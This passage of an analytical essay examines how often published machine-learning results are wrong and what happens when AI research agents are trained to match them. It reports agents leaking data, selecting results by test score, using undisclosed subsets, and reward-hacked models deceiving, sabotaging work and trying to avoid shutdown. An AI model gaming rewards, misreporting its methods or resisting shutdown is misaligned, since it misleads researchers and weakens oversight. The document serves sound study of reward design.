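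SAI, an organisation co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, ran a smaller project that looked only at the 168 oral papers ICML had selected from 23,918 submissions. The Chinese technology news site Huxiu describes the project in *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026). SAI completed 105 reproductions. It confirmed more than 40% of the paper's claims in 34 of them, and more than 80% in only eight.

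These figures support a weaker conclusion than the article's suggestion that many leading papers can't be trusted. The causes of failure it lists include mismatched results and exaggerated claims, but also missing files, incomplete instructions, code that no longer runs, and public models that have since gone offline. A paper can fail because a model it used went offline, even if every number in it was right when it was published.

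### Code audits at NeurIPS and ICLR

Li and colleagues found that 1,149 of 12,686 NeurIPS and ICLR papers (9%) had at least one reproducibility problem reported on GitHub. This rate depends more on how many people tried the code than on its quality, because a project without users gets no reports. A few popular projects had many reports, while most of the 1,149 papers had only a handful.

In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues audited a random sample of 100 papers with experiments from the main track of NeurIPS 2025. An agent compared each paper's claims with its released code, and a second pass then tried to refute the agent's findings.

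The agent could retrieve code for 87 of the 100 papers. It found 609 discrepancies in those 87, a median of seven per paper, and rated 388 of them medium or high severity. Only 8% of the papers had code that the agent could find for every result it tried to trace.

Eleven machine learning researchers checked 120 of the findings. They judged 1.7% to be incorrect and 10% to be either incorrect or trivial. This is much better evidence of accuracy than most automated audits have, but it doesn't show how many problems the agent missed.

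Most of the discrepancies were missing code or differences between the paper's description and the code. Missing code doesn't make a score wrong, but it prevents readers from checking it. A difference between description and code can be more serious, because the published score may be right for the code but wrong for the method the paper describes. Iversen and colleagues also found technical bugs and serious methodological problems, but they don't estimate how many papers have leakage or how many scores would change after a correction.

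### Comparing the rates

The figures range from 9% to 99%, mostly because they measure different things.

| Source | Population | Fault counted | Rate | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and Narayanan | 1,014 papers in 20 reviews, mostly medical or biological | Leakage | 55% | The list includes only reviews that found errors |
| Fazekas and Kovács | 100 highly cited papers on medical image processing | Inconsistent performance figures | About 30% | Arithmetic can't reveal leakage, and some errors may be trivial |
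| Destefanis and colleagues | 101 papers on defect prediction, chosen at random | At least one of nine issues | 99% | Poor reporting counts as well as poor design |
| Abid | 2,226 papers from ICML 2026 | At least one falsified or contested claim | 23% | Agents made mistakes, and reruns of leaky code count as successes |
| SAI, as reported by Huxiu | 105 oral papers from ICML 2026 | No more than 40% of claims confirmed | 68% | Missing or outdated material counts as failure |
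| Li and colleagues | 12,686 papers from NeurIPS and ICLR | At least one reproducibility problem reported by a user | 9% | Little-used code gets few reports |
| Iversen and colleagues | 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, chosen at random | No code found for at least one result | 92% | Missing code doesn't make a score wrong |

Iversen and colleagues' sample is the most similar to the papers used as reproduction targets, because the 100 papers in the RECLAIM benchmark are also from NeurIPS 2025. But they measured a fault other than leakage. The row that does cover leakage describes mostly medical and biological papers, which are a poor guide to NeurIPS. It would be a mistake to assume either that 55% of reproduction targets are wrong or that hardly any are.

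A direct estimate would require a random sample of such papers, with an expert correcting every suspected fault and rerunning the evaluation. Even a sample of 100 papers would be far more informative than anything in the table. If 10 of them had wrong scores, the 95% interval for the share affected would be about 5% to 18%. The obstacle is cost. Huxiu puts the median cost of fully reproducing one of the ICML oral papers at about $8,900, but 17 of them would cost more than $100,000 each, or over $1.7 million in total.

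## Published numbers as targets for AI agents

Nobody knows what share of published machine learning scores is wrong, but developers already use these scores to test AI agents. An expert normally needs a long time to judge an agent's attempt to reproduce a paper. A program can do much of this work by comparing the agent's number with the published one.

To turn a paper into such a task, a developer picks one result and decides how close an agent must come to it. The developer also limits the agent's computing time and chooses what to give it, such as the paper alone or the paper and the authors' code. The developer can measure the paper's method again and use the new measurement as the target instead of the published number.

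### How RECLAIM chooses and grades its targets

RECLAIM, the benchmark from the first section, uses published numbers as targets. Salunkhe and colleagues randomly sampled 1,000 papers from NeurIPS 2025. A language model identified each paper's central claim and searched for the code, data and trained models its authors had released. This left 620 suitable papers. Salunkhe and colleagues selected 200 of them, checked by hand what was available, and kept 100.

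Each paper's target comes from the experiment that needs the fewest resources while still supporting the central claim, so it is often not the headline result. For 62 papers, the agent has to come within 5% of a published value, unless the paper gives its own tolerance. Under the 5% rule, any accuracy from 75.4% to 83.4% meets a target of 79.42%. For 21 papers, the agent has to show that the method beats a baseline, and for 14 it has to reach a threshold. The other three have different or unspecified criteria.

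Salunkhe and colleagues divided the papers into three tiers by what the authors had released.

| Tier | What the authors released | Papers | Most papers reproduced by one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Code, data and trained model | 34 | 14 (41%), DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
| Retrain | Code, but no trained model | 33 | 9 (27%), DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Muse Spark 1.2 |
| Reimplement | No code, though the data are public | 33 | 5 (15%), Muse Spark 1.2 |

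An agent receives the paper, links to the released material and the target value. It has to work out the experimental settings from the paper, install the software and run the experiment. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, then audits the run:

1. It finds the target in the paper and notes the dataset, split and metric.
2. It traces the agent's number to the command that computed it.
3. It checks whether the agent used the same protocol, data split and scale as the paper.
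4. It looks for signs that the agent copied the number or scored its predictions against the wrong answers, and it can recompute the score from saved outputs.
5. It compares the number with the target and gives the run a score from 0 to 10.

A score of 8 or more counts as a reproduction. A serious breach, such as presenting a copied number as a measurement, reduces the score to 0. Matching the published number is not enough on its own. DeepSeek-V4-Flash obtained the published 46.3% for an object detection model but scored 4 because it evaluated the released model when the task required training one.

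The four agents reproduced 73 results in 400 attempts. Each agent had only one attempt per paper, so the rates are imprecise. The 95% interval for the best rate is about 25% to 59% in the Run tier and 5% to 32% in the Reimplement tier. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini agents because of their cost, and stronger agents might do better.

Human graders scored the same runs without seeing the auditor's scores. Measured against their verdicts, the auditor had an F1 of 0.82 at identifying reproductions. If its precision and recall were equal, the humans would have rejected about 13 of the 73 reproductions it identified. But the humans used the same rubric, so this comparison shows how well the auditor applied it, not whether the published numbers are right.

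### Whether any step tests the published number

No step in RECLAIM's selection or grading tests whether the published number is valid. During selection, the language model confirms that the chosen experiment could produce the chosen value, and a human checks the availability of material and the computing time. Salunkhe and colleagues tell the auditor that it is "not judging whether the paper is true". If the target's description contradicts the paper, the auditor must follow the paper.

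The rubric does address the problem in one case. An agent gets no credit for a reproduction if it computes the score from the authors' released predictions, because this "would return the same number even if the paper's number were wrong". The same objection applies to rerunning a leaky pipeline. An agent that runs the skin disease team's code on the file with duplicate patients will produce new predictions and get 94% again, which the rubric counts as a reproduction.

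Suppose the agent instead removes the duplicates and gets 82%. The accepted range is 89.3% to 98.7%, so the agent misses the target. The rubric has no category for a run that corrects the paper's evaluation, so the auditor would have to use an existing category.

| Score | Category in the rubric | When it might apply to a corrected evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | The authors' own pipeline, with a result just outside the tolerance | The correction changes the score only a little |
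| 6 | The right quantity, but a clear miss | The auditor accepts the corrected test as the same experiment |
| 5 | An honest reconstruction with a different result | The authors released no evaluation code |
| 4 | A large deviation from the protocol, without cheating | The auditor treats the correction as a deviation |
| 0 | A serious breach of provenance | The auditor decides that the agent ran a materially different experiment |

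None of these scores counts as a reproduction. The skin disease run would probably get a 6 or a 4, though this is inferred from the rubric and is not an observed grade. The agent could get a higher score by running the faulty version, reporting 94% as its result, and mentioning the duplicates, but it would earn nothing extra for finding them.

A corrected evaluation can still match the target if the fault had only a small effect on the result. For a published AUROC of 0.80, the tolerance is 0.04, about twice the average inflation that Roth and Sharma found for target encoding. Because the tolerance is relative, it also depends on whether the paper reports accuracy or error rate. If the target is 97.3% accuracy, anything above 92.4% matches, but if the same result is reported as a 2.7% error rate, only 2.57% to 2.84% matches.

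Agents get credit for corrections that restore the method a paper describes and lead to its published number. One paper on predicting links in networks sets a parameter to 0.9, but its released training script ignored that setting and used 0.5. Muse Spark 1.2 fixed the script, got an average precision of 98.90% over five runs, compared with the published 98.89%, and received a score of 10.

Another case shows that matching a paper's number can be poor evidence for its claim. LayerNorm Scaling changes how a language model normalises its internal values. The paper measures the benefit in perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The released code never applied the method, because it converted the option's name to lower case ("lns") and then looked for it in capitals ("LNS"). DeepSeek-V4-Flash noticed this, switched the method on, and trained one model with it and one without.

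| | With the method | Without it | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published perplexity | 25.76 | 26.73 | 0.97 |
| Agent's perplexity | 24.93 | 25.07 | 0.14 |

The run scored an 8 because its result of 24.93 is within 5% of the target, 25.76. The result without the method, 25.07, is also within 5%, so the agent would have matched the target without using the method at all. The method's improvement was only about a seventh of the published one. The auditor recorded this as a disclosed deviation, since the agent had trained only one model of each kind. Chance may explain some of the difference, but this run is much weaker evidence for the method than its score suggests.

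Missing the target is ambiguous too. In 76 of the 400 attempts, the agent ran the right experiment but got a number outside the tolerance. In some of these cases, the agent's number may be correct and the published one wrong. In one attempt, MiniMax-M2.7 ran the authors' own pipeline on a set of arithmetic word problems and got 39% instead of about 46%. The authors' test file had 200 problems, although the paper says 300. With 200 problems the standard error is about 3.4 points, so the gap could be due to chance. It could also come from the different test file, the agent or the paper. The run's score of 6 doesn't distinguish between these causes.

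### Rerunning code and rebuilding methods

Two older benchmarks are also built on the assumption that the paper is correct. One is CORE-Bench, which Siegel and colleagues published in 2024. Its agents rerun released code and have to recover known results. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, its developers excluded papers that did not reproduce because they saw no need to include them. Excluding them makes sense for testing whether an agent can run other people's code, since a failure is then more likely to be the agent's fault.

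The exclusion removes papers whose code is broken or gives different results, but not papers whose leaky code gives the published number every time. The published number therefore matches a fresh rerun for every remaining paper, so it makes little difference which one is used as the standard. Recent models score close to the maximum on CORE-Bench.

PaperBench (Starace et al., 2025) tests whether agents can replicate 20 ICML 2024 papers without the authors' code. A language model grades each attempt against a rubric that divides the work into many smaller requirements. The original authors helped write these rubrics, so they could correct misreadings of their methods, but not faults they didn't know about. If the skin disease team helped write a rubric, the rubric might require the random split, and an agent that kept all of each patient's records on one side of the split could lose credit.

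### Measuring the yardstick afresh

In two systems from 2026, agents try to improve on a paper's method instead of reproducing its number. Both systems turn papers into environments, meaning tasks with data, working code and automatic scoring.

In *RSI-Forge*, Wang, Yi and colleagues (2026) built 210 environments, each based on a paper, in 18 fields including robotics and statistics. An author agent writes the task, a simple starting solution, the evaluation code and new test data. A reproducer agent then implements the paper's method from the paper and the task instructions, without access to the test data or the author agent's version. The reproduced method's score on the test data becomes the baseline. A reviewer agent checks each stage, and the environment is rejected unless the reproduced method beats the starting solution.

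An agent that attempts the task gets the score

b(v) = (v − w)/(u − w),

where v is its result, w is the starting solution's result and u is an ideal result that may be out of reach. In a weather estimation task, the starting solution has an error of 1.786, the reproduced method 1.390 and the ideal 1.156. The reproduced method therefore scores (1.390 − 1.786)/(1.156 − 1.786), or 0.63. The formula does not include the published error, so a wrong published number can't become the yardstick. In the skin disease example, a clean new evaluation would set the baseline at about 82%, and the 94% would play no part.

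A new measurement can also be wrong. Of the 180 environments in the main set, 79% needed at least one repair during construction. In 37% of the repair records, the problem was that an agent could raise its score without doing the intended work. In the final versions of some environments, agents could still reach grading material.

The baseline can also be too low, because the reproduced method only has to beat the starting solution. In 68 of 120 environments, at least one of the four models Wang and colleagues tested beat the reproduced method. Some of those wins may reflect a poor reimplementation, much as weak baselines exaggerated gains in reinforcement learning papers.

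Lu, Konan and Liu (2026), in *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists*, present Scientist World, a collection of 1,000 environments that agents built from AI papers without human review. The builders reproduce each paper's method and its original evaluation, using the authors' code if it exists. An agent that attempts the task then gets a score for its improvement over the reproduced method:

FNI = 100 Σ w_c δ_c/(σ_c b).

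For each metric c, δ_c is the gain over the reproduced method, w_c is the metric's weight, and σ_c is the spread of results among a fixed group of leading models. The constant b sets that group's average absolute score to 100. A score of zero means the new method is as good as the reproduced one.

Lu and colleagues argue against rewarding agents for getting close to published numbers, because an agent could copy a number, or adjust its work towards it, without implementing the method. Their software rejects metrics with names such as "vs_paper", which would score an agent on how close its results are to the paper's.

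But they do use published numbers to check the builders' work. A reproduced method's scores must be within a small margin of the paper's unless the builders document a reason for the difference, and 99% are within that margin. This is surprising because builders may also shrink experiments to save computing time, which usually changes the numbers.

The check could keep a leak in place. A builder that removed the duplicates from the skin disease data and got 82% would have to justify the difference from 94%, while one that left them in would pass easily. Agents attempting the task would then work with a leaky evaluation, even though its reference score was newly measured.

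Scientist World keeps part of every evaluation hidden to catch methods that fit only the visible part. This works less well against a leak that affects both parts. If many patients in each part have copies in the training data, the model scores about 94% on both, so comparing the scores doesn't reveal the leak. Later builders also check earlier builders' work, and they sent 37% of the environments back at least once. But Lu and colleagues list four quality checks, and none is specifically for leakage.

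| System | What the agent does | Yardstick | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECLAIM | Reproduces one result | The published number, or a published comparison | Testing |
| CORE-Bench | Reruns released code | Known results of papers that reproduce | Testing |
| PaperBench | Rebuilds the method without the authors' code | A rubric written with the authors | Testing |
| RSI-Forge | Improves on a starting solution | A new measurement of the reproduced method, for comparison | Offered for testing and training |
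| Scientist World | Improves on the paper's method | A new measurement, checked against the published number | Testing and training |

Wang and colleagues offer RSI-Forge for training, but they kept the models' weights fixed in their experiments. Lu and colleagues did train a model, the small language model Qwen3-8B. They first fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples of research ideas and reasoning, then used GRPO, the reinforcement learning method from the dispute over random rewards, with 1,500 ideas that agents had already tested. A stronger model implemented the trained model's ideas for ten new papers. The median score rose from 41 before training to 84 after fine-tuning and 106 after reinforcement learning. The test was small, but the result suggests that environments built from papers can work as training material.

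None of these five projects, as described here, trained agents to match published numbers. RECLAIM has 100 test papers and 14 development papers, but no training set. It does have the automatic grading that such training would need, and the procedure used to create its tasks can also turn papers from later conferences into new ones.

### How screening changes the share of wrong targets

A developer who wants to use published numbers as targets can screen them first, by keeping only those that somebody has managed to reproduce. How much this helps depends on whether wrong targets are harder to reproduce than correct ones. If a share w of the candidates is wrong, and the screen passes a share m_w of the wrong targets and m_c of the correct ones, the share of wrong targets among the survivors is

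w m_w / (w m_w + (1 − w) m_c).

Suppose 200 of 1,000 candidate targets are wrong (an invented figure), and the developer reruns the released code for each and keeps those whose code works. If the code works equally often for wrong and correct targets, 20% of the remaining targets are still wrong. Rerunning the code removes targets with broken code, but it doesn't make the rest more likely to be correct.

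An independent reimplementation can do better because it may not repeat the original fault. The best agent matched 15% of all targets in RECLAIM's hardest tier. Suppose a reimplementation matches 15% of the correct targets and 2% of the wrong ones. Then 120 correct and four wrong targets remain, so about 3% of the remaining targets are wrong, but the developer has discarded 680 of the 800 correct targets.

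| Screen | Correct targets left | Wrong targets left | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| Rerun of released code, passes 41% of both kinds | 328 | 82 | 20% |
| One reimplementation, matches 15% of correct and 2% of wrong targets | 120 | 4 | 3% |
| At least one match in four independent reimplementations | 382 | 16 | 4% |
| One reimplementation, but it repeats half of the faults | 120 | 17 | 12% |

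Attempting each paper four times and keeping every target matched at least once would triple the number of targets kept, while the share that is wrong would rise only slightly. The gain would be smaller in practice, because agents tend to fail on the same difficult papers. The cost might be acceptable. At Muse Spark 1.2's average of $18.56 per run in RECLAIM, a single attempt at each of 1,000 papers would cost about $18,600, or $150 for each of the 124 targets kept.

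The last row shows the result when a reimplementation repeats some of the faults. New code still repeats a fault if the duplicates are in the public dataset, or if the paper's instructions include a misleading procedure such as point adjustment. If half of the wrong targets have faults like these, and the reimplementation matches them as often as it matches correct targets, 15 of those 100 survive. Two of the other 100 also survive, so 17 of the 137 survivors are wrong.

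The 2% also depends on the assumption that a correct evaluation would usually give a number outside the tolerance. With a tolerance of 5%, a clean reimplementation could match a slightly inflated score almost as easily as a correct score. A narrower tolerance would catch more inflated scores but also reject more correct ones because of chance variation.

Screening would also leave an unrepresentative set of papers, mostly small experiments. In RECLAIM, agents succeeded in only one of 48 attempts at the papers that needed the most computing time.

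Failing the screen is also very weak evidence against a paper. In the example with one reimplementation and a 2% match rate for wrong targets, the screen rejects 876 targets, of which 196 (22%) are wrong, only slightly more than the 20% among all candidates.

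## What a reward for matching a wrong number teaches

Screening misses some wrong targets, so an agent that trains on published numbers will encounter them. What it learns from them depends on whether it reruns the original code or has to build the method itself.

### Rerunning released code

The skin disease model's published accuracy is 94%, but its correct accuracy is 82%. An agent that gets the team's code to run on the team's data will reach about 94% and earn the reward for matching the published figure. To do this, it has to install old software, find the right settings and fix crashes, so training makes it better at these tasks, just as it would if the published figure were correct.

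But the agent has no reason to examine the evaluation, since finding the duplicate patients earns it nothing extra and removing them loses it the reward. Checking also uses some of its computing budget. If that lowered its chance of finishing from, say, 41% to 38%, training would tend to remove the habit of checking. Correct targets would contribute to this as much as wrong ones, because a check takes as long on either.

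### Rebuilding the method

If a paper has no released code, the agent has to write its own, and a wrong target has a more direct effect. A correct version of the method gets 82%, well below the 89.3% needed to match, while a version with a leak about as large as the paper's gets 94%.

GRPO, the reinforcement learning method from the dispute over random rewards, makes the steps in an attempt more likely if the attempt's reward is above its group's average and less likely if it is below.

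Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at the skin disease paper. Seven split the data properly and get about 82%. The eighth adds rotated copies of every photograph before splitting, which puts near duplicates in both sets, and gets 94%. The average reward is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or 0.331. The normalised advantages are

leaky attempt: (1 − 0.125)/0.331 ≈ +2.6

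each clean attempt: (0 − 0.125)/0.331 ≈ −0.4

Training therefore makes preprocessing before the split more likely. The seven clean attempts receive the same small penalty that a crashed attempt would. If the target had been the correct 82%, each clean attempt would have received about +0.4 and the leaky one about −2.6.

| Leaky attempts among eight | Advantage of each leaky attempt | Advantage of each clean attempt |
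|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.6 | −0.4 |
| 2 | +1.7 | −0.6 |
| 4 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| 7 | +0.4 | −2.6 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If none of the eight attempts matches the wrong number, or all of them do, their rewards are equal and the task gives no signal. Apart from lucky matches, a wrong target either leaves the agent unchanged or pushes it towards reproducing the fault.

The fault can be rare at the start. If 5% of attempts leak, about a third of groups of eight contain at least one leaky attempt. If 1% leak, about one group in 13 does.

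An agent that knows the target can also reach it with a clean model. Suppose the model has a true accuracy of 82%, and the agent tests it on 40 randomly chosen patients instead of 1,000. The score falls in the accepted range about 13% of the time. If the agent draws ten such samples and reports one that fits, it will match the target about 75% of the time. Training would then reinforce testing on small samples until one matches the target.

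### Random and systematic reward errors

Much of the research on faulty rewards concerns random errors, which do less damage. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, describe an automatic answer checker by two error rates. It rewards a share ρ₀ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ₁ of correct ones. A correct answer then earns 1 − ρ₁ on average and a wrong one earns ρ₀, so the difference is

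1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁.

If a checker rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones, correct answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.2. The reward still favors correct answers, though less strongly than with a perfect checker, and the errors average out over many attempts. Cai and colleagues developed two corrections for these error rates, and both improved training with artificial and real checking errors.

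A wrong target causes the same grading error on every attempt, so more attempts only repeat it. In the skin disease task, the reward rejects every clean attempt and accepts every leaky one that inflates the score by the right amount, so ρ₀ and ρ₁ are both 1 and the difference is −1. If 10% of the targets in a training set are wrong, the average error rate may look harmless, but the errors all fall on the tasks with those targets.

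In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic checker errors. They trained two small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose true answers a program can always compute. With a perfect checker, the share of correct answers rose from about 20% to 90%. They then added different errors to the checker and tracked the share of answers that were actually correct throughout training.

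| Error in the checker | Effect on the share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| Moderate random errors | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the true one | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls to nearly zero |

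The two words had different effects because the model used them in different kinds of answers. It could begin with "Certainly" and still do the arithmetic, but to use the word "python", it wrote a program and then made up the output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage, the average advantage that answers with a given feature would have under a perfect checker. Rewarding a feature with a negative conditional advantage made performance collapse if the feature was common before training. If it was rare, it usually faded, because correct answers still earned rewards and rarely contained it.

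Leaky preprocessing would have a negative conditional advantage in the skin disease task, since a perfect reward would give the leaky attempt −2.6. The experiments suggest that the risk is greatest if agents already leak often before training starts. But the comparison is loose, because the experiments used short sums rather than research tasks. Their checker also rewarded every correct answer, except in tests that rejected some on purpose, while a wrong target never rewards the correct result.

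The experiment with nearly correct answers is also relevant to the tolerance in a matching reward. After about 50 training steps, almost every answer was close enough to earn the reward, so the reward provided little signal for improving accuracy further. When Egashira and colleagues then accepted errors on only one side of the true answer, the checker accepted fewer wrong answers but the models ended up worse, apparently because the reward pushed their estimates consistently too high or too low. Leakage usually raises scores, so errors in published targets are probably one-sided too.

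### Training on answers known to be wrong

No one appears to have published an experiment that trained research agents on reproduction targets known to be wrong. The closest evidence comes from mathematics. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 problems after replacing some of the correct answers with wrong ones.

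Yang and colleagues distinguish wrong answers that the model might produce from those it can't. If the stored answer is a string that the model will never write, no attempt matches it, and the problem gives no signal. If it is a mistake that the model sometimes makes, attempts with that mistake earn the reward. To get such mistakes, they used wrong answers that the model had just generated. The same distinction separates a wrong target that no attempt reaches from one that can be reached through a leak.

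| Share of wrong answers in training | Average score, unreachable wrong answers | Average score, reachable wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, on which the model scored 24.8 before training. Reachable wrong answers did more harm at every level, and at 90% the model ended up worse than it had started. But from 30% to 70% the difference was only one or two points, which may be due to chance. The difference was clearer on three tests of other subjects, where the model scored 57.2 with 50% unreachable wrong answers and 49.1 with 50% reachable ones.

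The model still improved when half of its training answers were wrong and reachable. Some of this gain may come from learning the answer format, as in the dispute over Qwen2.5, but the result suggests that correct examples can outweigh many wrong ones. Yang and colleagues found that the model's accuracy initially rose even on problems whose stored answers were wrong, because what it learned from the other problems carried over.

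This may not apply to leakage. The wrong answers in the experiment had little in common, so learning to give one of them didn't help with the next. But preprocessing data before splitting it can raise the score in many papers, so an agent could learn that habit from a few wrong targets and use it on others. The experiment also measured only mathematical ability, not whether the model had picked up a bad research practice.

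In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) tested whether better training algorithms solve the problem. When 50% of the training answers were wrong, none of five newer methods did better than GRPO. On the AIME competition problems, performance showed signs of collapse after 400 steps, while a model trained on clean data kept improving.

According to Egashira and colleagues, Zhu and Kang also found that random answers eliminated the benefit of training, while wrong answers from another language model only reduced it. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Yang and colleagues, because a model would presumably produce plausible mistakes more often than random answers. The harm from a wrong answer probably depends on more than whether the model can produce it.

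A direct test would not be difficult, since Sharma's experiments used few resources to produce leaky and clean scores for the same datasets and models. A developer could train one copy of an agent to match the leaky scores and another to match the clean ones, then count how often each copy introduces leakage on new datasets.

### Leakage by agents without such training

An agent can be rewarded for a leaky attempt only if it makes one. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents do so when they build models to predict whether a patient will die in hospital. The main test used artificial patient records in which some columns, such as the length of stay and the procedures performed, contain information that is unavailable at admission.

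In one version of the task, the agent had to maximise the AUROC, with no mention of when the prediction would be made. In another, the agent also had to predict at admission and use no later information. Each agent attempted each version ten times.

| Agent | Runs with leakage, only the score specified | Runs with leakage, prediction time specified |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, September 2026 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
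| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DeepSeek-chat, August 2026 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-4o, August 2026 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The September results are better documented, because Bao and colleagues have no complete logs for August. They also tested Claude Fable 5.1 in a chat window, where it didn't leak under either instruction. The samples are small, so even with no leaks in ten runs, the true rate could still be as high as 31%.

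Choosing the leaking columns doesn't require any intention to cheat. A simple program that keeps adding whichever column most improves the score chose the same ones. Bao and colleagues attribute the agents' behaviour under the first instruction to an incomplete objective, since the agents did what the instruction asked.

In one experiment, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.78 when the agent removed the leaking columns. If a paper had published 0.86 with the same leak, a reward for matching it within 5% would accept anything from about 0.82 to 0.90. An agent would earn that reward if it ignored the rule about admission and lose it if it followed the rule. LeakBench didn't train agents on such a reward, so it shows only that current models can produce the leak and can avoid it when the instructions are clear.

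In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two systems that carry out whole research projects, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a classification task that no language model could have seen before, and secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels. A system with no access to those labels should therefore score at most about 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest leakage.

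The AI Scientist v2 showed none of the leaks that Luo and colleagues had defined in advance, and they concluded that Agent Laboratory hadn't looked at the test data either. But in four of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported accuracies between 97% and 100% after using only part of the data or creating its own dataset, sometimes without disclosing this in the resulting paper. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs, one of which scored 71%, above the 70% limit. A system can also reach a published number by choosing its own test data, and a check only for test data in training would miss this.

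Both systems also selected results by test score. Luo and colleagues gave each system five finished experiments and asked it to choose the best. They then reversed the order of the test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the highest test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that experiment before the change, but chose it in 49% of 200 trials afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. These systems used older language models, and newer ones may behave differently.

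### Whether learned cheating spreads

Training on wrong targets could also affect an agent's behaviour outside research. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples of an assistant exploiting flawed grading rules in harmless tasks. The models then exploited flawed rules in new tasks. One of them, GPT-4.1, also behaved badly in unrelated situations, for instance by trying to avoid being shut down.

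Researchers at Anthropic reported a similar result in November 2025, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks where the cheats worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage work in other tests. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated, but most of the other bad behaviour disappeared.

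An agent can match a wrong number without cheating in this sense. If it preprocesses the data before splitting and doesn't realise that this is a mistake, it may learn a bad habit without learning to deceive. The experiments are more relevant to an agent that first gets 82%, knows that this is correct, and then changes the split to reach 94%. Anthropic's evidence suggests that telling agents the task is to obtain the published number, even if it is wrong, might limit the spread to other behaviour. It would not teach them to evaluate models correctly.

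### Whether correct targets would outweigh wrong ones

All this might matter little if most targets are correct, because the same fault would then cost the agent its reward on most tasks. Suppose a share w of targets is wrong, and the fault produces a match on a share g of these. On a share c of the correct targets, the fault changes the score enough to cause a miss. If the agent makes the fault equally often on all tasks, the advantages on the two kinds of target are mirror images. Training then favours the fault only if

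w g > (1 − w) c, or w > c/(c + g).

When g is 80%, the result depends heavily on c. If the fault would spoil half of the correct matches, wrong targets dominate only when they make up more than 38% of the total. If it would spoil only 5%, they dominate at about 6%.

The lower figure may be realistic for some faults. For example, target encoding on all rows inflates the AUROC on average by only about half of what a 5% tolerance allows, so an agent could often make this mistake and still match a correct target. The agent would lose few rewards when the target is correct, but could win one on the occasional small dataset where the published score contains a large leak. However, faults that are usually this small also make few published scores wrong by more than the tolerance, so w would be small too.

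The calculation also assumes that the agent can't tell when the fault would help. An agent that knows the target can try a clean evaluation first and look for another procedure only if the result misses the target. This strategy earns the reward on both correct and wrong targets, so adding more correct targets doesn't discourage it and can even encourage it. For example, an agent that implements a method badly and gets 75% can use a leak to reach a correct target of 82%.

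Egashira and colleagues saw something similar when they alternated between a faulty checker and a perfect one. Using the perfect checker in one step out of ten was enough to restore most of the performance in the milder cases, but in the severe case they needed it in every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the habit the faulty checker rewarded and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

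A developer could also check each attempt and withhold the reward if it contains a leak. Luo and colleagues used a language model to build an auditor that checks for leaks. To test it, they inserted leaks by hand because natural ones were too rare. With access to the paper, the code and the logs, the auditor detected 83% of projects with data leakage and wrongly flagged 22% of those without. With the paper alone, its accuracy was no better than chance.

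On the skin disease task, this auditor would withhold the reward from about five in six leaky matches. But the clean attempts would still get no reward, because 82% is outside the accepted range. Whenever the auditor missed a leak, the leaky attempt would still have an advantage of +2.6. The check makes the harmful signal rarer but doesn't reverse it. The missed leaks may not be random. If the auditor always overlooks one kind of leak, training will favour that kind.

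### Screening, re-measuring and grading the procedure

The remedies differ most in how much they reward a clean attempt. The table gives the average reward for three attempts at the skin disease paper. For rules that check the procedure, the averages use the error rates of Luo and colleagues' auditor.

| Reward rule | Clean attempt, 82% | Leaky attempt, 94% | Clean but badly built model, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
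| Match the published 94% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Match the published 94% and pass the check | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Pass the check, whatever the score | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.78 |
| Match a new, correct measurement of 82% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Match a new measurement that repeats the leak | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Screening removes some tasks but doesn't change the reward rule for the rest. It can greatly reduce the share of wrong targets, but it also removes most of the correct ones, as the previous section showed. It also biases which wrong targets remain, and this matters for training. A screen that keeps only targets that some agent has matched independently removes the wrong targets that agents can't reach, which would have given no signal anyway. The wrong targets that remain are mostly those that an agent can match through its own mistakes.

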